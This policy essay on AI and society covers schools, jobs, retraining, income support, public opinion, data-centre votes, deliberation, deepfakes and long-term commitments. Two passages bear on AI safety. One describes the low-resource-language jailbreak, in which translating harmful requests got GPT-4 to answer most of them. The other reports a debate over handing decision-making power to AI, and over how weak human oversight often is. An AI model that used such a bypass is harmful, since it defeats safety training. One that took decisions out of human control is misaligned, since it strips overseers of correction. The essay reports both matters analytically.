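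The evidence for lasting learning gains from AI so far covers only about a week. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic with or without AI. Those who used AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test taken without it, and the gain persisted a week later, but their essays were not much better. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) found only marginal gains on a delayed maths test, and mainly when pupils had to get several answers right in a row before moving on.

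No study has yet followed a cohort to adulthood, because ChatGPT came out only in November 2022 and a child who was six then is ten now. Economists could measure what the American high school movement did for its graduates only after those graduates had been working for years. Governments could prepare for a similar study by keeping the records of these trials and asking families for permission to look up the children's later exam results and earnings. That would cost very little now, and it would be almost impossible to do later.

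### National programmes and local bans

Governments have to decide about AI in schools before that evidence exists, and they have made different choices. In September 2025, Estonia began its AI Leap programme, which gave about 20,000 upper secondary pupils access to AI tools and trained their teachers. The state runs it with private companies. Its supporters argued that teenagers were already using chatbots and would learn better habits at school than alone. Tiger Leap, which brought computers and the internet into Estonian schools in the 1990s, was an encouraging precedent.

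China wants AI education in primary and secondary schools to be almost universal by 2030, largely because it wants a workforce that can build and use the technology. The city of Beijing has required schools to give at least eight hours of AI lessons a year since autumn 2025. But under the education ministry's guidelines, primary pupils should not use open-ended generative tools by themselves.

In September 2026 New York City barred pupils up to eighth grade (about age 14) from using generative AI at school for a year. The mayor's office cites safety and "real, human instruction" as its reasons, and says the policy affects nearly 600,000 pupils, two-thirds of the total (*Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*, 2026). *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (Axios, 2026) reports that high school students may still use AI for certain purposes, and that candidates for Chicago's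 school board were signing a pledge to seek a three-year moratorium.

Los Angeles went further and blocked generative AI on the district's devices for pupils of all ages. Pupils aged 13 and over could previously use it under supervision after a lesson on digital citizenship, according to LAist. The district's chief academic officer called AI "an emerging technology" and said teaching and learning had to stay at the centre (Dale, 2026). A committee will recommend what to do in later years. Both bans grew out of parents' worries about technology in schools. Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, doubts that a complete ban is technically possible now that so many ordinary programs include AI.

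These policies overlap, even though some are called programmes and others bans. China restricts young children much as New York does, New York lets older pupils use AI as Estonia does, and Los Angeles is the exception. A one-year pause seems reasonable for young children, since there is little evidence that they would miss much. The case for a pause is weaker for a 17-year-old who will soon have to use AI at work or university. A school ban also doesn't stop pupils from having a chatbot on their phones do all their homework.

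The two districts blocked ChatGPT once before, in December 2022 and January 2023, and began easing those bans within months (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). Nobody learned much from those bans because the districts changed the rules for everyone at once. If New York lifts the current ban, it could use a lottery to decide when each school regains access over two years, then compare the schools' results. With hundreds of thousands of pupils, this would quickly become one of the best studies of AI and younger children.

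### Is AI taking jobs?

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US reported that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. According to Axios's *1m+ missing jobs*, white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall came from people employers never hired, and the researchers name AI as a possible cause.

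Goldman Sachs instead counted layoffs that companies attributed to AI, and found a much smaller number. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reports 208,000 of them between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, in a country where employers lay off or dismiss around 1.7 million people in an ordinary month. Goldman does see AI weighing on marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. It also estimates that construction work connected with data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend. Those jobs help workers such as electricians, but they don't help most graphic designers.

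Both numbers could be right, because a firm that stops recruiting graduates and lets older staff retire can shrink for years without laying anyone off. But they are weak evidence about AI. Executives may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, because that sounds better than falling sales, or they may avoid mentioning AI because doing so makes them unpopular.

The result of comparing job numbers with a trend depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. If a country starts with 60 million office jobs, six years of growth at 2 per cent a year would bring the total to 67.6 million, while growth at 1.5 per cent would bring it to 65.6 million. The difference of about 2 million jobs is larger than the whole shortfall that Burning Glass reports.

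Other things changed at about the same time. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and technology companies had hired far too many people during the pandemic. One way to account for this is to compare workers within the same firm, who all face the same interest rates. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen did so with American payroll records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work, while employment of their older colleagues held steady.

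Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard reached a different conclusion in Denmark the same year. They linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records, and ruled out an average effect of more than about 2 per cent on pay or hours. But their study covers only the first two years after ChatGPT's release, and an average over all ages can miss a fall among young workers. AI agents have improved a great deal since then, so neither study is a good guide to AI's effects on work in 2027.

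AI has probably made it harder for some young people to get a first office job without yet causing mass unemployment. The American unemployment rate was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, although HRD America reports that payrolls fell by 6,000 that month. Governments should watch wages as well as jobs, because pay lagged far behind output during Engels' pause, and a count of jobs alone would not have shown this.

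### What happens when governments retrain people

Remedies for job loss are easier to judge, because economists have studied them since long before chatbots existed.

| Remedy | Best evidence | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| General retraining | Randomised trial in 28 American areas | No measurable rise in earnings from funding the training, after 30 months | Typically a few thousand dollars a person |
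| Training tied to a sector's employers | Several American randomised trials | Earnings 14 to 39 per cent higher the year after training | About $5,000 to $28,000 a person |
| Wage insurance | American comparison by age; Canadian randomised trial | More people back in work, by roughly 4 to 10 percentage points | Up to $10,000 a person in the American scheme |
| Swedish transition agreements | No randomised trial | Over 85 per cent of displaced workers re-employed within a year, for whatever reason | About 0.3 per cent of payroll |
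| Singapore's SkillsFuture | No randomised trial | Many people take courses; effect on pay uncertain | Credits of S$500, and S$4,000 more from age 40 |

The American trial of general retraining included nearly 36,000 jobseekers. The research firm Mathematica reported in 2017 that one-to-one help from job centre staff raised people's earnings, but that adding money for training did not raise them further. Many people in the groups not offered this money found training elsewhere, so the trial compared more training with somewhat less.

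A programme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade had better results. Benjamin Hyman (2018) estimated its effect by comparing applicants whose cases went to more and less lenient officials, since this made approval partly a matter of luck. Approved workers earned about $50,000 more in total over ten years, but their yearly advantage had disappeared by the end. Their new skills became less valuable within ten years even in the relatively calm economy of the 2000s, and AI could make this happen considerably faster.

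Staff at sector programmes ask local hospitals, manufacturers or IT departments what they need, choose applicants who are likely to finish, train them for those jobs and help them get hired. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed trials of these programmes in a 2020 working paper and concluded that they work mainly by getting people into better-paid industries. One of the most expensive, Year Up, costs about $28,000 per person, and employers pay more than half of that in return for interns. Its young graduates have earned around $7,000 to $8,000 a year more than the comparison group, so the programme pays for itself within a few years.

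Sector programmes may not work for everyone. They turn many applicants away, and the trials included only those who passed the screening. Most trainees were also young or on low wages, so the results may not apply to a 52-year-old insurance clerk. Some of the best results came from training people for IT support, which AI agents are learning to do. A trainee may also get a job that somebody else would have had. In a French trial of help for unemployed young graduates, published in 2013, Bruno Crépon and colleagues found that the gains came partly at the expense of other jobseekers, especially where jobs were scarce.

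Wage insurance pays people who take a lower-paid job after losing a better-paid one. Under the American scheme, a worker aged 50 or over who lost a job to trade and found a new one paying less than $50,000 could claim half the difference in pay for two years, up to $10,000 in total. Someone who went from $45,000 to $35,000 would get $5,000 a year and reach the cap after two years. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive (2024) compared workers on either side of the age cutoff and found that the offer got people back to work sooner and raised their total earnings. They calculate that it paid for itself through higher taxes and lower unemployment benefits. Congress nevertheless let the wider programme lapse, and no new groups of workers have been able to join since July 2022.

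Canada's randomised trial of wage insurance in the 1990s had less impressive results. It offered a more generous 75 per cent of the loss in earnings for up to two years, but raised the proportion of people who found full-time work within six months by only about 4 percentage points. Wage insurance therefore looks like a cheap way to soften a fall in pay, with a modest effect on how fast people find work. If a million Americans a year claimed the maximum, the payments to each year's claimants would total $10 billion.

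In Sweden, unions and employers have run "job security councils" since the 1970s. Employers pay a levy of about €120 a year for someone who earns €40,000, and an adviser often starts working with people during their notice period. Since 2022 the state has also paid experienced workers up to 80 per cent of their salary, subject to a cap, to study for up to 44 weeks. The councils' effect is hard to separate from the effects of Sweden's strong economy and long notice periods. The early start is still worth copying, because people find a new job more easily while they are still employed.

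Singapore gives training money directly to individuals. Citizens aged 25 and over got S$500 for approved courses from 2016, and in 2024 those aged 40 and over got another S$4,000 for courses more closely tied to jobs. They can also get up to S$3,000 a month while they study full-time. The second round looks better designed than the first, since S$500 will pay for an enjoyable short course but rarely for the training needed to change careers. Open credits also attract fraud. In 2017 a criminal gang used fake companies and trainees to steal almost S$40 million from the programme.

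If the jobs evidence is right, the people losing out seem to be graduates who never got a first job. Most of these remedies wouldn't help them, because wage insurance, Swedish councils and help for laid-off workers all require a previous job. Programmes like Year Up fit these graduates best, but the programmes rely on employers who want beginners. A government might therefore have to pay part of a beginner's wage for the first year or two, as several European countries do for apprentices.

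### If there is permanently less work

AI companies have proposed larger measures. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei proposes different measures depending on how badly AI disrupts work. If AI mainly forces people to change jobs, he favours wage insurance, training grants, better matching of workers to employers, and tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs. If it permanently reduces the demand for human work, he thinks a significant part of the labour force will need long-term income support. That could be a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, funded by taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains. It could also be universal capital accounts, which give each person investments of their own.

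OpenAI made a similar case in *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* in April 2026. It suggested a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a share in the growth from AI, and a safety net that would expand automatically when measures of job loss pass a set level.

Retention incentives make sense if the disruption is temporary, because they keep a team together until the firm has found new work for it. But most of the money goes to employers who would have kept their staff anyway. David Autor and colleagues (2022) studied the US government's pandemic loans to small firms, most of which the firms never had to repay, and found that each job saved for a year cost about $170,000 to $258,000. Congress designed that programme in a hurry, and a narrower one should do better. But if AI can do a job for a tenth of the cost, a subsidy only postpones the layoff, and giving the money directly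 to the worker would do more good.

Critics of basic income usually object that people will stop working. The best American test so far, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, helped to fund, gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 others $50 a month (Vivalt et al., 2024). Those with the larger payment were 2 percentage points less likely to work and worked a little over an hour less each week. That is a real drawback while employers need workers, but it would hardly matter in the situation Amodei describes, where they don't.

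Money is a bigger obstacle. Paying $1,000 a month to some 265 million American adults would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, close to half of what the federal government spent in 2025. Amodei expects fast growth to create the tax base. He may well be right if AI makes the economy boom, but the payments would have to start when people lose their incomes, possibly years before the boom raises enough tax revenue. Depending on the payments would also be risky, because each new government could cut them.

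Capital accounts partly avoid that danger, because people own what is in them. By making everyone an owner, they would also counter the shift of income to owners that Allen blames for Engels' pause. But they need a lot of money or a long time to grow. To draw $12,000 a year at 4 per cent, a person needs $300,000. Giving that to every American adult would cost about $80 trillion, roughly two-fifths of everything American households own. A deposit of $1,000 at birth, growing at 5 per cent a year after inflation, would be worth only $2,400 at 18, which could supplement a wage but not replace it.

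Most countries would also struggle to tax the profits from AI. The United States can tax the companies that profit most, but Estonia and Sierra Leone have nothing comparable to tax, and would lose wages to firms that report their profits abroad. Neither company's plan for American households helps other countries much.

It would be sensible to agree in advance on what triggers payments to people who lose their income. Amodei wants governments to improve their tracking of job displacement, but proving that AI caused a given loss will probably remain difficult, and people without an income can't wait for economists to agree. The trigger could instead ignore the cause, with payments beginning once the share of 25- to 54-year-olds in work has been, for example, three percentage points below its 2025 level for a year. A similar rule would have paid out in the United States after the 2008 financial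 crisis, when the share fell by about five points. AI didn't cause that fall, but most people who were out of work would still have welcomed the payments.

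## How do public consent and culture shape the result?

Permanent payments to people without work would need taxpayers who accept the cost, and a school ban on chatbots needs parents who support it. Governments also have to find out how much harm from AI people will accept, usually through surveys. They hold votes less often, and only occasionally ask a group of citizens to study the question before answering it.

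### Trust in AI and trust in governments

People can worry about AI and still trust their government to handle it, or do neither. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, from spring 2025, asked about both. A 2025 survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne asked about trust in AI systems themselves. Two American polls date from 2026, one from Pew Research Center and the other in AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

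| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, spring 2025 | 28,333 adults in 24 countries, plus Americans | Does the growing use of AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | In the median country, 34% more concerned, 16% more excited, 42% equally both |
| Pew, spring 2025 | The same | Do you trust your own country to regulate AI effectively? | Median of 55% do |
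| Melbourne and KPMG, 2025 | Over 48,000 people in 47 countries | Are you willing to trust AI systems? | 46% are |
| Pew, June 2026 | 3,488 American adults | More concerned or more excited? | 52% more concerned, 9% more excited |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | American adults | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

About half of Greeks and half of Americans told Pew in 2025 that they were mainly concerned about AI, but 44 per cent of Americans trusted their country to regulate it, compared with only 22 per cent of Greeks. In India the figure was 89 per cent, although only 14 per cent of Indians had heard a lot about AI. Indian respondents were probably expressing confidence in their government more than approval of its AI policy. Pew found the same pattern elsewhere, including in the United States, where 54 per cent of Republicans trusted the country to regulate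 AI, compared with 36 per cent of Democrats. A change of president could therefore move the national figure without any change in the rules.

Foreign regulators generally did worse. The median was 53 per cent for the EU, 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China, which is a problem for the many countries that will get their AI from the United States or China.

Using AI is also a poor sign of consent to it. Many more people in the KPMG survey used AI regularly than were willing to trust it. Someone whose employer or bank has switched to AI may have little choice about using it.

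American concern has grown from 37 per cent in 2021. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults consider it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many say the same of protecting workers, and around half say so of promoting innovation. These answers are less helpful than they look because respondents didn't have to choose between priorities. They could call human control, jobs, the environment and economic growth all very important, but a minister has to trade them off.

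### The votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, some Americans voted on whether to restrict the construction of data centres, the warehouses full of computers that AI companies need in large numbers. CNBC counted 41 such local measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The pollster Alex Lundry used a broader count of 47 and reports in *Data Center Doldrums* (2026) that the side favouring restrictions won 46 of them, typically with about 77 per cent of the vote.

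Some of these were votes against decisions officials had already made. The council in Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres for data centres in February. Residents gathered signatures to force a vote and overturned the rezoning by about four to one, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed over the summer.

Secrecy is common in these deals. Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026) describes a $3.6 billion project in Boyce, Louisiana, a town of about 1,000 people. Officials negotiated it under nondisclosure agreements and code names such as "Project Lightning". A local board approved the deal in April with little discussion, and the state announced it in May. At a town hall in June, residents learned they could not see the environmental study. Officials said companies won't negotiate without secrecy, and the developer's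 chief executive cited insider trading law, though he admitted the agreements feel "sneaky to people". Researchers in Virginia found nondisclosure agreements in at least 25 of 31 projects.

In nearby West Feliciana, officials refused to sign any nondisclosure agreements and put the whole contract online. Residents still worry about water, noise and tax breaks, but they know the terms of the tax breaks. The $10 billion project went ahead, so secrecy was evidently not essential. Bisnow reports that Microsoft promised in March to stop using these agreements with local governments.

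Some evidence suggests that voters may have rebelled because nobody had asked them. In a national survey that OpenAI paid for and Lundry cites, 28 per cent said that politicians not listening had affected their vote, more than the 23 per cent who cited the data centres themselves. Mahoney (2026) reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that citizens, rather than officials, started more than half of the measures.

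However, Lundry's breakdown of the results suggests that most voters wanted to stop data centres more than they wanted a say. Measures that gave people a say, such as public hearings or a town vote on large projects, did worst, averaging 51 per cent of the vote, while advisory votes on whether to have data centres at all averaged 81 per cent against. The only measure defeated, in Harwood, North Dakota, was a rule requiring an independent review and a public hearing. The process measures did not mention data centres by name, so some voters may have missed the connection. Still, a better procedure might only have let voters stop the data centres sooner.

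People also object more to data centres close to home. New Jersey voters split evenly on data centres in the country as a whole, but 65 per cent opposed one in their own town. The landslides exaggerate national feeling because the votes were held in places where opponents had organised, though an NBC exit poll did find 76 per cent opposed to a data centre in their community.

In the survey that OpenAI funded, people named electricity bills more often than any other worry about data centres. Rutgers Policy Lab's *Are Data Centers Raising Your Electric Bill?* (2026) reports that residential electricity prices rose by roughly 20 per cent between 2021 and 2024, but concludes that data centres are mostly not raising bills yet.

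The best evidence on the past supports that answer. In *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) estimate that growth in data centres between 2019 and 2024 lowered average household rates by about 6 per cent, because more customers shared the fixed costs of the grid. Developers may choose states where power is cheap, so the researchers used the 1947 interstate plan to account for this. Fibre-optic cables mostly follow big highways, so states with more miles in the plan attracted more data centres for reasons that have little to do with today's electricity prices. The researchers' institute gets much of its money from electricity companies, which benefit from selling electricity, but they say openly that the result may not hold for the much larger sites now being built.

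Data centres will probably raise household electricity bills in Texas. In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) modelled all 371 data centres that companies have announced there for 2030. If all of them are built, household power would cost an extra 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour in the peak season, or about $20 a month for a home that uses 1,200 kilowatt-hours. About two-thirds of the increase comes from higher wholesale prices and the rest from new transmission lines. If developers could build gas plants next to the data centres, the increase would fall to 0.92 cents, or about $11 a month. Not all of the 371 will be built, so these figures are probably too high.

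Voters were therefore mostly wrong about what had already raised their bills, but they may well be right about what comes next. A council that asks voters early will still lose if it has nothing to offer them. It could start by requiring the developer to pay for the power plants and lines the site needs. The industry chose to spend on campaigns instead, and Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, judges that this achieved very little.

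### How public deliberation works

A vote records what people think on the day. Public deliberation is an attempt to find out what they would think after looking into the matter. A citizens' assembly usually works like this:

1. Organisers contact thousands of people at random, then choose among the volunteers so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, region and education.
2. Members hear evidence from experts and interested parties who disagree with each other.
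3. They discuss it in small groups, with a facilitator who stops anyone from dominating.
4. They draft recommendations and vote on them.
5. The government responds in public, saying what it will do and why it rejects the rest.

Taiwan's best-known experiment in public consultation, vTaiwan, was open to anyone. Volunteers from g0v, a community of civic-minded programmers, set it up at a minister's request after protesters occupied the legislature in 2014. In 2015 they used it on a bitter dispute over Uber, whose drivers were competing with licensed taxis.

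The discussion ran on Polis, a website where people write short statements and others vote to agree, disagree or pass. Nobody can reply to a statement, so there are no quarrels to join. The software puts people who vote alike into groups, then looks for statements that do well in every group. Roughly speaking, it multiplies together the share of each group that agrees. With invented figures for 700 taxi supporters and 300 Uber supporters:

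| Statement | Taxi supporters who agree | Uber supporters who agree | Everyone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Uber | 95% | 10% | 69.5% | 0.95 × 0.10 ≈ 0.10 |
| Insure every paying passenger | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0.65 × 0.65 ≈ 0.42 |

A simple majority vote would put the ban first, but Polis puts insurance well ahead. Participants who see this have a reason to write more statements that the other side could accept. However, a statement can score well by being bland.

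In the real case, both camps supported insurance and fair competition. Officials, Uber and taxi representatives then discussed the results in a meeting that anybody could watch online. In 2016 Taiwan's transport ministry created a new class of taxi that could take bookings by app and did not have to be yellow. The dispute continued, and Uber left Taiwan for two months in 2017 after heavy fines, came back using licensed hire cars, and faced tighter rules again in 2019.

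By 2018 vTaiwan had dealt with 26 issues, and by its organisers' own count about 80 per cent had led to government action, a term that can cover many things. The participants were self-selected and presumably more comfortable online than most Taiwanese. The government never had to follow the results, and the process became much less active once volunteers tired and ministers lost interest.

In March 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry consulted the public again, this time inviting people at random. Fraudsters were running online advertisements in which AI-generated versions of famous people recommended bogus investments. The ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and chose about 450 volunteers to match the population. They met by video in groups of about ten, and large majorities wanted platforms to verify who was paying for advertisements and to share liability for victims'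 losses. In July parliament passed a law requiring both.

That is about as good a result as any assembly on AI has had, and it closes a gap in European liability law. But the government already wanted to act on fraud, so the assembly may have done more to strengthen the law than to bring it about. Only about one in 450 people who got the text took part, and matching volunteers by age and region doesn't make them typical in their interest in politics.

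Belgium brought together 60 randomly chosen people for three weekends between February and April 2024 to discuss AI in the European Union. They produced sensible recommendations, but negotiators had already settled the main terms of the EU's AI Act in December 2023.

Critics say that officials can ignore an assembly they dislike. In France, for example, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without filter", but the government then dropped or weakened many of them. In 2021 the members rated its response 3.3 out of 10. Legislators need the freedom to reject proposals, because voters can remove them but not an assembly. A deadline for a written answer to each recommendation would at least make them reject proposals openly.

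### Real people and fake ones

No one could have expected the man in Kolkata to hear that Ajoy's voice was fake. In a 2025 study, Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid found that listeners thought a cloned voice and the real one belonged to the same person about 80 per cent of the time. They recognised a cloned voice as artificial only about 60 per cent of the time, not much better than chance.

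If people cannot judge a recording by its sound, they have to judge it by who vouches for it. Weyl and colleagues suggest treating recordings like paintings again, which nobody takes as proof that something happened. Several governments have introduced rules to help. The EU requires disclosure of realistic AI-generated content, California requires watermarks that free tools can detect, and China requires the consent of anyone whose face or voice a service imitates. Fraudsters will ignore the rules that honest companies follow, so an unlabelled recording could seem more trustworthy than it should.

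Weyl and colleagues also want "personhood credentials", which let someone prove online that they are a real and unique human without revealing who they are. These rely on zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical technique for showing that a claim is true without revealing anything else. For example, a visitor to a website could prove that she holds a valid identity card and is over 18 without giving her name. The mathematics works, and some age checks already use it, but the social problems are harder. People can sell or lend a credential, and those who can't get one may lose access to services, as some of the poorest people in India did under the country's biometric identity system.

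Teaching everyone to be suspicious also has a downside. In experiments with over 15,000 Americans, published in 2024, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno found that politicians who dismissed a true scandal as fake gained support when people had read about the scandal, but not when they had seen it on video. The study mostly predates cheap and convincing AI video, so the exception for video may not last. Checking with a second source is a better habit to teach, because it works whether or not the first message was real.

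### Disclosure, art and companions

Most people say they want to know when others have used AI, but they trust people less for disclosing it. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 experiments, published in 2025, with students, investors and other groups. People who admitted using AI for a task lost trust compared with those who said nothing, and people lost even more when someone else exposed them. A norm of voluntary disclosure will therefore be weak, because honest people lose trust by following it and anyone who expects to go undetected is better off staying silent. The loss of trust might shrink once nearly everyone uses AI, but nobody has shown that yet.

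AI can help individual writers while making writing as a whole less varied. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked nearly 300 people to write very short stories, some with ideas from AI. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as better, especially those by less creative writers, but these stories were also more alike. Individual authors have little reason to care about that similarity, but publishers, prize juries and arts funders might, and they can respond without a law.

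AI companions, chatbots that people treat as friends or partners, have spread faster than research on them. In a 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers by the charity Common Sense Media, 72 per cent had tried one and about half used one regularly. The same year, researchers from MIT and OpenAI followed 981 adults who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Heavier users ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, but participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. Although the effects remain uncertain, California has since January 2026 required operators of companion chatbots to make clear that the chatbots are not human where users could be misled, and to have a procedure for users who mention suicide. These rules cost companies little and would be worth having even if companions turned out to be good for most people.

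### Small languages

Language affects safety directly. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages with little online text, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 79 per cent of them, compared with under 1 per cent in English. Newer models have probably closed much of that gap, but a country cannot assume this if developers rarely test models in its language.

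Some communities have built their own tools. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected over 300 hours of speech in ten days from about 2,500 volunteers who read sentences aloud. It used the recordings to train software that transcribes Māori with about 92 per cent accuracy, and it keeps control of them under a licence that requires any use to benefit Māori. People contributed quickly because they trusted the broadcaster. A foreign company might have struggled to get the same response, however much it paid.

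Singapore has worked on a larger scale with SEA-LION, a family of open models for Southeast Asian languages. The region may be unusually receptive. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), its people are consistently the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it. A regional model will usually be less capable than the best American ones, so it is best suited to jobs such as answering questions about local benefits, where knowing the language and customs matters more than general ability.

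### Which decisions should people keep?

In November 2026 the heads of AI companies argued publicly about giving AI decision-making power. Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI both said humans should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei told critics it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek, and said AI should stay subject to democratic processes. Axios stood by its report.

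Wang and Altman run competitors of Anthropic, and "humans in charge" is easy to favour. Amodei more usefully distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. If driverless cars kill fewer people, insisting on human drivers means more deaths, and a parliament can still ban the cars if it changes its mind. The distinction is less clear for software that decides housing benefit claims, which is completing a task when it decides a single claim but is close to setting policy when it decides all of them.

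Requiring a human to sign off on AI decisions doesn't ensure human control. The legal scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in 2022 and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the checking these policies expect. An official who has two minutes per case and no way to see the reasoning will approve almost everything. It seems better to use AI only in jobs where people can inspect its decisions, appeal against them and switch the system off. Eight in ten Americans want AI under human control, but they have not yet had a chance to say which jobs it should be kept out of. A citizens' assembly would suit that question well.

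Many specialists expect the public to settle AI's role without deliberately choosing it. *Hundreds of global technology experts call for resilience infrastructure and radical change*, from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports a 2026 canvass of 386 experts. About 56 per cent expected advanced AI to influence, guide or control most or nearly all human decisions and activities, and the group's greatest worry was the loss of human agency. The respondents were not a scientific sample, so the percentages describe only them, and their essays are informed opinion. "Influence" also covers everything from a film recommendation to a prison sentence.

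### The case for leaving culture alone

Most of those experts want institutions to prepare people for AI. The policy analyst Adam Thierer disagrees about the danger and expects people to cope because they have "such remarkable coping capabilities". Governments have misjudged new media before. In 1954 the US Senate held hearings on whether comic books caused delinquency, and publishers responded with a strict code that shaped the industry for decades. The psychiatrist Fredric Wertham had caused much of the alarm. In 2012 the historian Carol Tilley went through his papers and found that he had altered and exaggerated his evidence.

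It is also debatable whether governments should involve themselves in cultural questions about AI. People reasonably disagree about whether a poem written with AI is worth reading or whether a chatbot can be a friend, and a ministry has no special insight into either question. China's plan to use propaganda to create a favourable atmosphere for AI is a warning of where official interest in culture can lead.

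But even when culture is left alone, groups with a stake in it still shape it. Motoring interests taught Americans to blame the "jaywalker", and a company that earns more when people talk to its AI companion for longer has a similar interest in what they come to see as normal. Thierer's argument is strong for matters of taste, where people can try something and give it up, but much weaker for children, and for fraud, where victims lose their money before they can adapt.

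## What keeps a national commitment going for decades?

One government can't finish the work of protecting children and fraud victims from AI, and the next may have other plans. Britain's Climate Change Act is a good test of how long such a commitment can last. Only three MPs voted against it in 2008, and it has remained law through seven changes of prime minister. But in June 2026, 93 MPs opposed its latest target, and the Conservatives, who once supported the Act, now promise to repeal it.

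### Why long commitments fail

Long programmes usually cost money well before they do any visible good. Suppose one costs £1 billion a year for ten years and prevents £3 billion of harm a year from the sixth year on. Over the decade it prevents £15 billion of harm at a cost of £10 billion. But a minister who faces an election after four years will have spent £4 billion with no benefit yet to show voters. Annual budgets make this worse, because in any one year a cut to prevention does less obvious damage than a cut to hospitals.

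Voters may not reward politicians for prevention. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness, even though, by the researchers' estimate, each dollar spent on preparedness saved about $15 in later damage.

The people who lose from a measure are also often better organised than those who gain. Suppose a rule that delays large first-time bank transfers would save 50 million people an average of £4 a year each and cost five banks £20 million each. The total savings would be £200 million, twice the total cost. But each bank could afford to hire lobbyists to protect its £20 million, and hardly anyone would write to an MP to save £4. The economist Mancur Olson made the general argument in 1965.

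Even a government that stays in office and keeps the same aims can fail to carry out its own plan. Time inconsistency means the plan that looked best in advance no longer looks best when the time comes to act, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Suppose a government wants every hospital to buy a £2 million backup system, and warns that it won't rescue any that refuse. Half of the hospitals without the system will suffer a serious cyberattack, and each recovery costs £10 million. Leaving a hospital closed would do £50 million of harm to patients, so the government will pay for the recovery when an attack comes. Managers expect this, so they spend the £2 million on something else, and the government ends up paying an average of £5 million per hospital.

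Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the problem in 1977, using the example of people who build houses on a flood plain because they expect the government to protect them later. A common remedy is to hand the decision to a body with less reason to give in, such as an independent central bank that sets interest rates. For the hospitals, a law requiring the backup system from the start would also work.

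### Carbon budgets

The Climate Change Act originally required the UK to cut its emissions by 80 per cent from 1990 levels by 2050, and since 2019 the target has been net zero. Parliament works towards it through "carbon budgets", each of which is a legal limit on emissions over five years. Fankhauser, Averchenkova and Finnegan (2018), in *10 years of the UK Climate Change Act*, explain the process:

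1. The Climate Change Committee, an independent body of experts, recommends a limit about 12 years before the period begins.
2. Ministers propose a limit, and must explain themselves if it differs from the committee's.
3. Parliament votes on it.
4. Ministers publish a plan for meeting it.
5. The committee reports on progress every June, and ministers must reply by 15 October.

The committee cannot order anyone to do anything, and the Act sets no penalty for missing a budget. Enforcement depends on embarrassment and the courts. The High Court ruled in 2022 and again in 2024 that ministers' plans fell short of what the Act required, and the ministers had to write new ones.

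One experienced politician told Fankhauser and colleagues that MPs worry less about the effect on their constituents when they have to think so far ahead. But most of the MPs who vote for a target will have left Parliament before anyone has to meet it. The latest carbon budget allows 535 million tonnes for 2038 to 2042, according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 2nd June 2026* (2026). That is 107 million tonnes a year, compared with 407 million in 2025.

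Legal duties can keep work going under a minister who dislikes it. Owen Paterson, a climate sceptic, became environment secretary in 2012, when his department was due to write the first national programme for adapting to climate change. One of his civil servants recalled that he created "a lot more work" for them. But the law required the programme, so the department found the staff and published it in 2013.

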